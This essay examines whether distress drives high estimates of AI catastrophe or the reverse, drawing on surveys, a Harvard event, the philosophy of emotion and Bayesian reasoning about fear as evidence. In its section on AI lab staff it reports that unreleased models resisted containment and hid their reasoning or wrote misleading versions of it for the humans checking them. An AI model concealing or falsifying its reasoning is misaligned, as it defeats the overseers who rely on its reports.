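If researchers find that analysts make more pessimistic earnings forecasts on cloudy days, they know the forecasts didn't cause the weather. The direction of influence is less clear when an AI researcher is miserable and puts the chance of catastrophe at 40%. Her misery may have raised her estimate, but anyone who sincerely believed there was a 40% chance of losing everyone she loves would have reason to be miserable, however she arrived at that number.

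### What each explanation predicts

If a survey showed that distressed people give higher AI catastrophe estimates, at least five causal explanations would fit the result. Distress may raise the estimate, which is what critics usually have in mind. The estimate may cause the distress. Each may increase the other. Something else, such as an anxious temperament or pessimistic friends, may cause both. Or anxious people may be more likely to take up AI safety.

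| Explanation | What comes first | Estimate, if distress lifts for an unrelated reason | Distress, if good news lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress raises the estimate | Distress | Falls | Stays |
| The estimate causes distress | Estimate | Stays | Falls |
| Each feeds the other | Either | Falls | Falls |
| Temperament or friends produce both | Temperament or friends | Stays | Stays |
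| Anxious people enter the field | Anxiety, before the job | Stays | Stays |

Timing alone is weak evidence, because someone may be anxious for years and then come across a good argument. The last two columns are more useful because they describe how distress or the estimate responds when the other changes.

If distress and estimates increase each other, they needn't keep rising indefinitely. Suppose bad news adds 0.4 to a researcher's log-odds of catastrophe, each further point of log-odds adds half a standard deviation of distress, and each standard deviation of distress adds 0.6 to the log-odds. The news then raises her distress by 0.2, which adds 0.12 to her log-odds, which raises her distress by 0.06, and so on. In total, her log-odds rise by about 0.57. If her estimate started at 10%, the news alone would raise it to 14%, and the feedback would add another two percentage points. Her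 distress and log-odds would keep climbing only if these effects were much stronger.

Selection can make anxiety and high estimates look related when they are not. Suppose that half of a population of 4,000 is anxious and half has high estimates, with the two traits unrelated, so that each of the four combinations has 1,000 people. Ten anxious people with low estimates go into AI safety, as do ten calm people with high estimates and 30 anxious people with high estimates, but no calm people with low estimates do. Of these 50 recruits, 40 are anxious and 40 have high estimates, compared with half of the population in each case. Someone comparing the field with everyone else might conclude that anxiety had raised the estimates. Someone who looked only inside the field would find that anxious people were less likely to have high estimates, since 30 of the 40 anxious recruits have them, compared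 with all ten calm ones.

### The case for distress coming first

The fullest argument that distress drives pessimism about AI comes from inside the community that worries about it. In *Consider chilling out in 2028* (Valentine, 2025), a writer who joined that community in 2011 suggests that many of its members may carry a pain from infancy, before they had words or a sense of time. On this account, they can't remember the pain, so it affects how they see the world instead, and they can express it only by describing horrors. When friends agree that the horrors are terrifying, they feel heard but not comforted, so they describe something worse.

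Valentine isn't sure that this happens and isn't attached to the details. He also grants that the AI problem is real. He suggests that people can use a real problem to voice an unrelated pain, and that they will then choose what they say for its effect on listeners, with less regard for accuracy. He compares the way people talk about AI to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise forever. His parents had told him about earlier terrors, including air that would become unbreathable by the 1970s, overpopulation, and the supposed end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. If a fear stays as intense while its object changes, it does look as if the fear came first. But his list also includes climate change, which is not a baseless scare, and past false alarms about other things don't show who is right about AI.

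In an earlier essay, he went further, arguing that if your body is in emergency mode over something that won't kill you in the next few minutes, you aren't perceiving reality accurately. He also compared constant thinking about AI doom to drinking, as a way of numbing a feeling the thinker would rather not face. The first claim confuses whether a physical reaction is useful with whether the estimate of the danger is accurate. A racing heart may be useless against a danger that is years away and still accompany a correct estimate of that danger, as it does in someone waiting for a biopsy result.

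Many readers responded to the essay, and they were divided. Several said that their inner lives were nothing like what it described and that they still thought AI would probably wipe out humanity. One objected that the argument would work against anything a person cares about, including a baseball team. Others recognised themselves or people they knew. One described two friends whose dread about the environment seemed to be ordinary anxiety that they had attached to a respectable cause, which kept them from seeking help for it. The most informative reply came from a reader who said the description fitted how he used to operate and that calming down would have been excellent advice. He was no longer distressed, but he still thought AI might kill everyone.

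That matches the table's prediction for a case where distress wasn't keeping his estimate high. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a belief can outlast its cause. He may have settled on a figure while he was frightened and kept repeating it.

### A test set for 2028

Valentine suggested two ways to check his idea. He proposed that if the situation in January 2028 felt much as it did in June 2025, people should seriously consider that their own distress was behind the sense of mounting doom. He also predicted that if distress biases people's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, they will keep finding that it is further off than they thought, although he called this a slow and noisy way to find out.

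Readers raised two good objections. First, most people with short forecasts expected the critical period to fall around 2032 to 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would prove very few of them wrong. Second, a delay is evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, but it is little evidence about how dangerous it will be.

The test may never be run. By the end of 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and the public warnings that followed in September, the situation no longer felt as it had in mid-2025. On Valentine's account, people in distress would have said that things were getting worse whatever happened, while on the rival account they said so because things were getting worse. Both accounts predict the same statements when events really are becoming more alarming, so such a period can't distinguish them.

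The same discussion contains better evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, said that his forecast for the arrival of human-level AI had moved about a year later over the previous twelve months. He found it "really nice, psychologically" to see it lengthen, which hadn't happened between 2020 and 2024. Another reader had expected superintelligence around 2035 to 2045, gave up that forecast by 2018 because progress seemed too slow, and returned to it after OpenAI's GPT-3.5. If past distress fixed such forecasts, they shouldn't move back and forth with the evidence like this. Kokotajlo's mood also seems to have followed his forecast. However, these forecasts are about when AI will arrive, and neither man gave a probability of catastrophe that changed with them.

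### Testimony that belief comes first

Many people describe becoming distressed after they came to believe the risk was high. A mother who takes the risk seriously wrote in an online essay that reading *AI 2027* had left her in tears. The idea of very rapid change terrified her, but much less than the idea that her son might not grow up. She also wrote about her friends. One had a couple of months of low mood after AI advanced faster than expected. Another had accepted the risk for some time, but felt it only after talking to somebody in a similar family situation. This last case separates belief from feeling especially well, because the friend already believed in the risk and then became able to picture the loss more easily.

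The writer was shaken when a friend's spouse received a diagnosis with a 1% chance of death. She noticed that she gave humanity less than a 99% chance of surviving advanced AI, yet felt normal much of the time. This fits the finding that feelings respond weakly to probability, and it limits how closely distress can follow an estimate.

Distress can depend on how much attention someone gives a risk, as well as on how likely they think it is. One man had trouble sleeping while he was reading *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, before bed. He didn't connect the two until his girlfriend did. He stopped reading it and slept well again, presumably without having decided that humanity was safe. Avoiding a subject can therefore relieve distress without changing the estimate, so calm is weak evidence that someone thinks the risk is low. In *For every ailment under the sun*,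 a speech to people with similar worries, Duleba says that someone facing the possible end of humanity can easily panic or look away.

Some people with very high estimates don't break down. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity*, Yudkowsky explains how he copes with expecting the world to end. He considers the character driven mad by approaching doom a boring cliché and declines to play that role. He reminds himself that the end of the world isn't about him. He also decides to stay sane, and does so by refusing to imagine himself breaking down, since he thinks people often do dramatic things because they expected to. He doubts this will work for others.

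Yudkowsky says that some suffering may be as direct as the pain of touching a hot stove, and that he has no simple way to switch it off, but he rejects letting distress control his behaviour. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the piece, replied that he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk and had found it helpful to choose not to be. If people can become more or less dramatic without changing their beliefs, a critic who infers a forecaster's emotional state from the tone of her posts is learning mostly about her style.

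### How far to trust what people say about themselves

People cannot easily observe what causes their beliefs. On the mood-as-information theory, a person mistakes her existing mood for a reaction to the question, so she would sincerely report that the arguments had convinced her. The man who lost sleep over *The Precipice* did not recognize the book as the cause, even though it was on his bedside table. If he could miss that, a researcher could miss an influence on her probability estimates that has been present since childhood.

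Valentine argues that people can't detect the pain by introspection, which would make their denials almost no evidence against his theory. He admits that people without the pain might have trouble proving they don't have it. But the same reasoning weakens the testimony in his favour, because a reader who suddenly recognises the pain in himself may only have found a persuasive story about an unhappy period.

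Testimony is more reliable about whether distress or a high estimate came first than about which caused the other, because people can often date a depression or a change of mind, especially if they kept a diary. It is also enough to refute sweeping claims. One calm person who expects catastrophe shows that distress isn't necessary for a high estimate, and one miserable person who expects to be fine shows that it isn't sufficient. Testimony can't be used to estimate how common each case is, because people who feel insulted by an essay are more likely to reply to it, and those whom AI has upset most may have stopped reading about it.

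### Temperament, company and the mood of a period

Some people propose causes that would affect both the estimate and the distress. *How much do personal biases in risk assessment affect*, a short forum post, suggests as a stray thought and without data that anxious people who distrust strangers and like to stay at home will be the most worried about AI, and trusting thrill-seekers the least. Masley (2026) acknowledges in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* that, as someone who is upbeat by temperament and likes markets and new technology, he is drawn to whatever beliefs about AI would suit that kind of person. This is an attraction to an identity, which he could feel in any mood, so improving his mood wouldn't remove it.

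Clearer Thinking, a group that runs psychological studies online, found some support for a shared cause among the public. It asked about 16 possible concerns about AI, and people who worried more about one tended to worry more about all the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. A single factor accounted for about half of the variation. An underlying belief about AI could explain this just as well as an anxious temperament could, and the same is true of the general factor of doom that Heninger suspected.

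Data on people who already work on AI safety provide only weak evidence that the field attracts unhappy people. In a comparison prompted by *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem*, 29% of the AI safety group reported hopelessness or depression, while two studies of early-career academics found symptoms of depression in 24% and 26.5%. The surveys used different questions, so the true rates could differ moderately in either direction. But these figures don't support the assumption that people in AI safety are far more likely to be depressed than others doing insecure, competitive work.

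A person's company may matter more than their temperament, and a whole culture can have the same kind of influence. In *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, the philosopher Torres (2026) describes an "existential mood", a public mood that comes from the answers a society takes for granted to questions such as whether humanity can die out, how likely that is, and whether it could happen soon. On Torres's account, nearly everyone assumed for most of Western history that humanity was indestructible. The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes thought that people would vanish from the earth but later return, and Christians believed in immortal souls. In the early 1850s physicists discovered the second law of thermodynamics and saw that it would eventually make the earth uninhabitable. A sense of cosmic doom followed, which H. G. Wells brought to a wide readership before Bertrand Russell expressed it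 in 1903.

If that history is right, it is a large-scale case of belief causing distress, since depression didn't lead physicists to discover the second law of thermodynamics. An earlier episode in the same history fits this pattern less well. Byron wrote *Darkness*, a poem about the end of all human life, in 1816, decades before the second law, during a dark, cold summer that followed a volcanic eruption. The weather may have made extinction easier to imagine before there was a scientific reason to expect it.

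Torres defines an existential mood as arising from assumed answers, so the concept can't serve as evidence that the answers come first. It does suggest how the causes in one person might differ from those in the culture. The first people to take AI extinction seriously had to work through arguments. Someone who joins them today may absorb the gloom and the estimate together, from the same friends, and learn the arguments later. In that case, neither the feeling nor the estimate caused the other. The phrase in Torres's title came from a friend who said around 2017 that every day felt like a funeral. Language models had not yet frightened people, and the friend was sad about the state of the world in general. Sadness like that can easily become sadness about AI later.

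### The Harvard audience

A public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 gave researchers a chance to observe changes in estimates over about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, matched the answers of 89 people who completed anonymous surveys before and after the event.

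Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, or about 0.26 in log-odds. The size of the rise depended on how much people had already heard.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
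| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers' estimates may have risen because the arguments were new to them, which is the obvious explanation, or because the alarm was new. Both explanations predict the largest rises among people who knew the least, since someone who has been familiar with the idea of extinction for years has already heard the arguments and had time to get used to the fear. The survey had no question about mood, so its results can't be used to distinguish between the two.

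Confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident too. Kestin and Soares interpret this as people updating their beliefs. The rise is slight evidence against fear as the main cause, because frightened people usually feel less certain. But it is consistent with hopelessness, which brings certainty, and with the ordinary effect of hearing a confident speaker. Some people may also have felt pressure to agree with the talk they had just attended, even though the survey was anonymous.

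A question about fear at the end of the evening would have been of limited help, because listeners might have raised their estimates out of fear or become frightened because the argument had convinced them. A follow-up survey a month later would have been more useful. The immediate alarm should have faded by then, so a rise that lasted would be harder to attribute to it. Kestin and Soares also had no comparison group, and their matched sample leaves out 40 people who answered the first survey but not the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to skip the second survey, the true average rise was smaller than in the matched sample.

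### Surveys that come close

No published study appears to have measured both people's mood and their probability of AI catastrophe. The closest is *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, an American survey in which most people rejected statements predicting doom. People with less neuroticism (a lasting tendency towards negative feelings), less loneliness and better social lives tended to see AI more favourably. According to PsyPost's *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*, the researchers asked about mental health diagnoses and randomly chose some participants to spend at least ten minutes with a chatbot first. But they did not randomise loneliness, so the survey can't show whether it affects people's views of AI or the reverse. Their doom scale also measured agreement with statements rather than probability, and someone can firmly reject "AI will take over the world"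 while giving it a 10% chance.

A larger body of work measures anxiety about AI, but mostly about things other than catastrophe. *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German* surveyed 3,270 adults and compared their AI anxiety with symptoms of depression and general anxiety, but its scale covers changes in a person's own life. *Depression and Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Among Chinese University Students* measures anxiety about learning to use AI, losing one's job to it, its misuse, and humanlike machines, and a student could score high on most of these while thinking extinction absurd.

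*Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that 96% of 300 participants feared death and 93% feared condemnation, and it presents this as anxiety in an age of rapid AI progress. But one of the items, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety", doesn't mention AI, so participants could have agreed with it without being anxious about AI.

### Climate change and nuclear war

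Researchers have made more progress on this question for climate change. In 2014 the psychologist Sander van der Linden used a survey of 808 people in Britain to compare rival accounts of how feelings about climate change relate to its perceived risk. He wrote each account as a set of equations and checked how well it fit the pattern of answers. The account in which perceived risk produces the feeling fit better than the one in which the feeling produces perceived risk, but an account in which each influences the other fit best.

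This is the strongest reason to expect a loop in the case of AI, but it rests on a survey taken at one time. To estimate influence in both directions from such a survey, a researcher has to assume that certain other factors affect only the feeling or only the perceived risk. If such an assumption is wrong, the estimated directions can be wrong too.

Following the same people over time avoids some of this. Kari Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish teenagers and found that those who were often afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have a common mental disorder, such as depression, five years later. The fear came first, which fits the idea that contemplating catastrophe harms people, but an anxious temperament could have produced both the early fear and the later disorder. And the researchers measured how often the teenagers felt afraid, which, as with AI, may have little to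 do with how likely they thought a war was.

### A study that could find the direction

A good study of AI would start before people enter the field, for instance with students applying to AI safety programmes and to other technical courses. Every month for two years, it would ask for their distress and their AI catastrophe estimate, always with the same wording. Two equations describe what the researchers would look for, with estimates in log-odds:

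estimate next month = *a* × estimate now + *b* × distress now

distress next month = *c* × distress now + *d* × estimate now

A positive *b* would suggest that distress raises estimates, and a positive *d* would suggest that high estimates cause distress. The researchers should compare each person with her own average rather than with other people, because a lasting temperament that raises both distress and estimates could otherwise look like one causing the other. They should also record events unrelated to AI, such as a bereavement or a broken engagement, because news about AI cannot explain a rise in estimates that such an event causes.

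Monthly records would still miss causes that change at the same time as mood, so the study also needs experiments. One reader of Valentine's earlier essay suggested asking whether people who believe in the risk and take up a mental health practice feel better, and whether they then stop believing. To test this fairly, researchers would randomly choose half of a distressed group to be offered help immediately and offer it to the rest three months later. Treating insomnia or starting people on regular exercise would reduce distress without discussing AI. Some therapies would be unsuitable because they teach patients to question the evidence for what they fear, which would change the estimate by argument.

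If relief lowered the log-odds by 0.3, enough to take an estimate from 10% to 7.6%, the study would need about 130 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That assumes a spread of 2 in log-odds, as before, and a correlation of 0.9 between one person's estimates three months apart. Without the earlier estimates for comparison, it would need about 700 in each group.

The other experiment would change the evidence participants see. Half would read a batch of real, encouraging results from safety research immediately, and the other half would read it a month later. If the first group's estimates fell and their distress then fell over the next few weeks, their high estimates had been causing at least some of the distress. In both experiments, researchers should ask about parts of the problem, such as whether companies will notice a misbehaving system in time, as well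 as the overall probability of catastrophe, because people may simply repeat their overall estimate from memory.

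## Whether fear of AI can itself be evidence

If encouraging safety results would calm a frightened researcher, her fear depends at least partly on the evidence. Someone who can't see that evidence might then learn something from her fear, as a nervous passenger does from a flight attendant's face during turbulence. A forecaster's fear could therefore be a reason for other people to raise their estimates, as well as a reason to discount hers, which is how critics treat it.

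1. People can pick up signs of danger that they can't yet put into words, and feel afraid because of them.
2. Some people feel this kind of fear more often when there is danger than when there isn't.
3. Learning that such a person is afraid should therefore raise our probability of danger.
4. AI researchers who fear a catastrophe are in this position.

There is good evidence for the first step. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, describes nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers took them through particular cases and identified signs they had relied on, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

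The third step follows from the second by ordinary probability theory, so the dispute is mostly about the second and fourth.

### Whether fear perceives danger

The philosophers Sabine Döring and Christine Tappolet argue that emotions are perceptions of value, or something very similar. On this view, fear presents a thing as dangerous in roughly the way sight presents a tomato as red. That would explain why a person can stay afraid of a spider she knows is harmless, since visual illusions also persist after we know they are illusions.

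Supporters of a rival "reactive" theory hold that a person must recognize that something is dangerous before she can fear it, so fear can't be how she finds out. Díaz and Tappolet reply in *Reasons for Fear* that believing a tiger is about to attack is enough for her to fear it. She needn't first class the tiger as dangerous, and fear may be how she comes to see it that way. Much of their evidence is about how people talk about fear, which can't show how often frightened people are right.

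This dispute matters less for AI estimates than it may seem to. If the reactive theory is right, a researcher learns nothing from her own fear, but other people can still learn from it that she has noticed something or believes she has.

A harder problem for both theories is that fear responds only weakly to probability, as in the electric-shock experiments. A revolver is dangerous whether it has one bullet in six chambers or one in a hundred, so fear of it is accurate in both cases. Similarly, a researcher could be right to fear AI without knowing whether the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 20%.

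Sabine Roeser, a philosopher of technology, argues that emotions draw attention to moral features of a risk that calculations leave out, such as whether the people exposed to it consented and whether they share in the benefits. An AI researcher may be frightened partly because a few companies are taking a risk on everyone's behalf. If so, her fear may be a good reason to object to a 5% chance of catastrophe, but it isn't a reason to think 5% is too low.

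In *Emotional Insight*, Michael Brady objects to comparing emotion with perception. "I can see it" is usually a good enough answer when someone asks why you think a tomato is red, but "I'm afraid" is a poor answer when they ask why you think a house is unsafe. On Brady's account, fear holds our attention on a possible danger and pushes us to look for reasons, and those reasons are what justify the belief. Fear of AI would then be most useful soon after a researcher notices something odd. If she has looked for ten years and can cite only the reasons everybody knows, her fear adds little to them.

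But Brady is mainly concerned with what justifies the frightened person's own belief. An outsider can treat her fear as evidence of danger as long as she is more likely to be afraid when the danger is real.

### Fear as error and fear as values

Sunstein doubts that public fear is a reliable sign of danger. In *Laws of Fear*, he argues that mental and social processes inflate people's estimates of risk. Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) write in *Fear of Democracy* that he would give authority over risks to experts insulated from politics.

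In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan sets out three theories of how emotion relates to judgments of risk. In the first, which comes from economics, people weigh costs and benefits sensibly and the emotion is a by-product of the result. In the second, which is Sunstein's, feelings replace careful weighing and lead people into systematic error. Kahan prefers a third, in which emotions help people see what stance on a risk fits their values. On this view, someone who judges a disputed technology is partly judging what it would mean for society to tolerate it, and whether that would honour or insult what she cares about.

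Kahan offers this as a defence of emotion, and it may be a good reason for regulators to listen to frightened citizens, but it is a poor reason to treat fear as evidence about probability. If a woman fears AI because she hates to see a few rich companies decide everyone's future, she would hate that just as much if the technology were certain to be safe.

Sunstein's remedy doesn't fit AI well either, because many of the people who fear it are experts. Kahan and Slovic (2006) add in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural worldviews pervade expert assessments of risk as well as popular ones. An expert's fear deserves extra weight only if her experience has made it more accurate.

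### What makes an intuition reliable

Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the failures of intuition, while Klein studied its successes among firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed, concluding that skilled intuition needs an environment regular enough to provide valid signs and enough practice with feedback to learn them. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a broad consensus among researchers that expertise in judgement emerges only under conditions that can be specified.

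Recognizing infections in newborns meets both conditions, because there are early signs and a nurse learns within days whether she was right. Long-range political forecasting does not. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experts were no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Forecasts of human extinction fall even further short, because nobody can score them.

People also cannot tell by introspection which of their intuitions are skilled. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence depends largely on whether the information is consistent, so weak evidence can make people very sure if it is repeated. A researcher who encounters the same worry among colleagues, in their reading and on social media may feel certain for that reason alone.

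Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. His predictions came true because he infected the patients himself, by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between.

This is a strong reason not to treat a researcher's fear as a direct measure of the chance of extinction. But Kahneman and Klein also stress that professionals are often expert in only part of their work. Auditors, for example, can be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, somebody who tests AI models every day might have a good sense of when a model is concealing something, because she can investigate and often find out whether she was right. That skill would not necessarily give her any special insight into whether AI will end civilisation.

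AI companies could test whether unease about a model is evidence of hidden misbehaviour by having testers record how uneasy each model makes them before they see the full results. Suppose testers felt uneasy about 60 of 100 models that turned out to be hiding misbehaviour, and 20 of 100 that weren't. Unease would then be three times as likely when a model was hiding misbehaviour.

### The emotional oracle

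Experiments in *Feeling the Future* (Pham, Lee and Stephen, 2012) suggest that trusting one's feelings improves forecasts of ordinary events, which the researchers called the emotional oracle effect. In six of their eight studies, they asked some people to describe two occasions when they had rightly trusted their feelings, and others to describe ten. Ten are harder to recall, and people who struggle tend to conclude that their feelings are less trustworthy. In the other two studies, the researchers asked people how much they trusted their feelings.

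| What people predicted | People in study | Result with high trust in feelings | Result with low trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic nominee, 2008 | 229 | 72% correct | 64% correct |
| Box-office ranking of three films | 171 | 48% | 24% |
| Winner of *American Idol*, 2009 | 104 | 41% | 24% |
| Dow Jones index in a week | 135 | off by 480 points | off by 655 points |
| College football final (knowledgeable fans) | 306 | 57% | 47% |
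| Local weather in two days | 52 | 47% | 28% |
| Local weather in two days | 116 | 36% | 17% |
| Local weather in two days | 175 | 54% | 21% |

Pham and colleagues think that feelings summarise a great deal that people have learned without noticing. The limits of the effect fit this explanation. Trusting their feelings helped football fans who knew a lot about the sport but not those who knew little. In the last weather study, it helped people forecast their own weather but not the weather in Beijing or Melbourne. It also helped with forecasts two days ahead but not two weeks ahead, where 31% of those who trusted their feelings were correct, compared with 29% of those who didn't.

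These results are weaker than they appear in the table. In the election, *American Idol* and football studies, everyone predicted the same single event. If trusting their feelings merely inclined people towards Obama, they would have done worse than the others had Clinton won. Those who trusted their feelings about *American Idol* still did worse than a coin toss between the two finalists. The stock-market forecasters knew the previous day's level, and simply repeating it would probably have beaten both groups. The weather studies were small, but they are better evidence because people in different places predicted different weather. On a simple comparison of the percentages, chance alone would produce gaps as large as those in the first weather study and the election study nearly one time in five, a weaker result than the paper reports.

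No independent team appears to have published a replication. There are also doubts about the method of asking for a few or many examples. According to Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a project that repeated 12 experiments in a large national sample reproduced all except the study on which this method rests. But when Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined published and unpublished studies of the method, they found a moderate effect.

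Even if the effect is real, it gives only limited support for treating AI researchers' fear as evidence. The researchers have the background knowledge, but the long-run future of AI seems more like the weather in two weeks than the weather in two days. The studies also concerned the sense that one outcome "feels right", and none tested whether fear makes forecasts more accurate.

### How far one person's fear should move an estimate

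Probability theory gives a rule for using someone else's fear, however reliable or unreliable it is:

odds after = odds before × P(fear | danger) / P(fear | no danger)

Suppose 60% of people in a researcher's position would be afraid if AI were going to cause a catastrophe, and 40% would be afraid if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5. A frightened researcher who put the probability of catastrophe at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, before counting the fear as evidence should move to odds of 1.5 to 9, which is about 14%.

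The rule applies to calm people too, so anyone who cites frightened experts as evidence also has to count calm ones. On the same figures, 40% would be calm if catastrophe were coming and 60% if it weren't, so learning that the researcher is calm should lower the estimate from 10% to about 7%.

The ratio also depends on what the listener already knows. If the researcher's fear comes wholly from published arguments that the listener has read and weighed, those arguments would make her just as afraid whether or not they were misleading. The ratio is then 1, and his estimate stays at 10%. If he raised it, he would be counting the arguments twice.

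If a researcher is frightened because she watched a film about killer robots, her fear isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. The film would have been just as frightening if AI were safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her fear is evidence if it comes from watching a model hide its reasoning during an internal test, since she would be more likely to see that if the danger were real. Suppose 60% of researchers who run such tests would come away frightened if there were danger, and 30% if there weren't. A listener who knows nothing about the test and thinks the probability of danger is 10% should then raise it to about 18%. If he reads the full test report, her fear should no longer affect his estimate, unless she noticed something the report leaves out.

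People often have both kinds of fear at once. If she saw the film the night before the test, she might come away frightened 90% of the time if there were danger and 75% of the time if there weren't. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2 instead of 2, so the listener should raise their estimate of the danger only to about 12%. Her fear is less informative because the film makes her more likely to be frightened even when there is no danger. A permanently anxious temperament would have the same effect.

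A listener can also count a speaker's fear twice. If fear has already helped raise her estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe from 10% to 15%, the listener would do this by adopting her 15% and then adding a little more because she sounds scared.

### Staff who have seen the unreleased models

The case for treating fear as evidence is strongest when the fearful people know things the public doesn't. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the humans checking them.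 Staff disagreed about whether this could be fixed, and some wanted the companies to stop training new models.

Headlines often use "fear" to mean little more than "think", so they are partly about beliefs. But AI company employees have expressed the emotion too. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he and his colleagues were simply scared, and that he would give up his shares for a 1% better chance of getting through this alive. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of progress "frankly terrifying" and said in the same post that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction.

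What these people have seen bears directly on how hard the models are to control, and only indirectly on whether there will be a catastrophe. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 40% chance that the unreleased models are seriously hard to control. He puts the chance of catastrophe at 19% if they are and 4% if they aren't, which makes 10% overall. He also thinks staff are three times as likely to be frightened if the models are hard to control. Their fear then raises his 40% to 67%, and his estimate of catastrophe to 14%. This makes their fear fairly weak evidence of catastrophe, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5, compared with 3 for the models being hard to control. Even if he became certain that the models were hard to control, his estimate of catastrophe would only reach 19%.

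Colleagues' fears overlap as evidence, because colleagues see the same tests, read the same messages and have lunch together. If 24 employees were afraid for independent reasons, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, an outsider should go from 10% to over 99.9%, which is absurd. A rough statistical correction for the overlap treats *n* people whose fears have a correlation of *r* as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent people.

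| Correlation between colleagues' fears | Equivalent number of independent people | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.3 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 14% |

Whether fear of AI is evidence of danger depends mostly on how correlated people's fears are, which nobody has measured. Some of the correlation comes from shared evidence. The rest may be contagion, in which one person becomes afraid because another is. If nine engineers are frightened only because a tenth is, their fear adds no evidence beyond hers.

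The September statements illustrate the problem. Zeteo collected warnings from nine people over 72 hours, but most of them were answering Coxon's posts or Hubinger's reply to him. They may well have been afraid for years, each for their own reasons, and only said so in the same week. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that the view was common among her peers. That might be independent testimony, but some of those peers may be the people who posted.

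Selection also matters. If the two companies have 8,000 employees between them and 2% would be frightened by any powerful model, however safe, a reporter could find two dozen frightened employees among those 160 whether or not anything was wrong. Mills describes a debate inside both companies about whether to train new models at all. This is more informative than a count, because such a debate would be surprising if only a habitually anxious few were worried.

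Employees also have financial reasons to sound confident, which makes their fear stronger evidence of danger. Cynics reply that calling a product terrifyingly powerful is good marketing. If staff would claim to be frightened in order to promote the product, their claims are not evidence of danger. Coxon and Thomas both denied doing this, and Coxon's denial is more persuasive than a post from a current employee because Coxon had just resigned.

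Mills' readers can still count the same evidence twice. Someone who has already raised his estimate because the models resisted control in tests shouldn't raise it again by the full amount because the testers are afraid. But Mills' account gives few details, so the testers' fear may still be evidence of how bad the results were. If the companies publish the tests in full, outsiders will learn much less from the staff's feelings about them.

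## Whether explaining an estimate by emotion counts against it

People usually bring up a forecaster's fear to dismiss her estimate. Commentators began doing this within days of Coxon's resignation in September 2026, and people who share his worries often dismiss sceptics' views as emotional in much the same way.

### How each side explained the other

Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, gives several psychological explanations for warnings like Coxon's. He argues that people who have watched many films about murderous robots come to think such an outcome likely. He also says that those who spread the warnings mostly hear from each other and get drawn into saying whatever wins them more attention. As evidence of the last point, he asks why else anyone would call a book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, though an obvious alternative is that Yudkowsky and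 Soares believe the title is true.

Other critics attributed the warnings to money or culture. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) explained them as a way to attract investment. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) wrote that he thought Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. But he quoted Kate Devlin of King's College London, who said their posts tapped into "our very primal fears". Three weeks later, Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry had exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and that its leaders now seemed to believe their own myth.

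People who take the risk seriously tend to talk of denial. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) calls sceptics "deniers" in its title. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) quotes Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who chairs the International AI Safety Report, as saying of emerging risks that "we can't be in total denial". An article on Big Think argues that people who thought AI progress was stalling were in denial, the first stage of grief, because they feared that humans would lose their place as the most intelligent beings. Mind Matters (2026) objected that this treats an opinion as a coping mechanism, and that the article named nobody who held the opinion. AI capabilities did keep advancing quickly, so anyone who expected a stall was wrong, but being wrong doesn't show that they were grieving.

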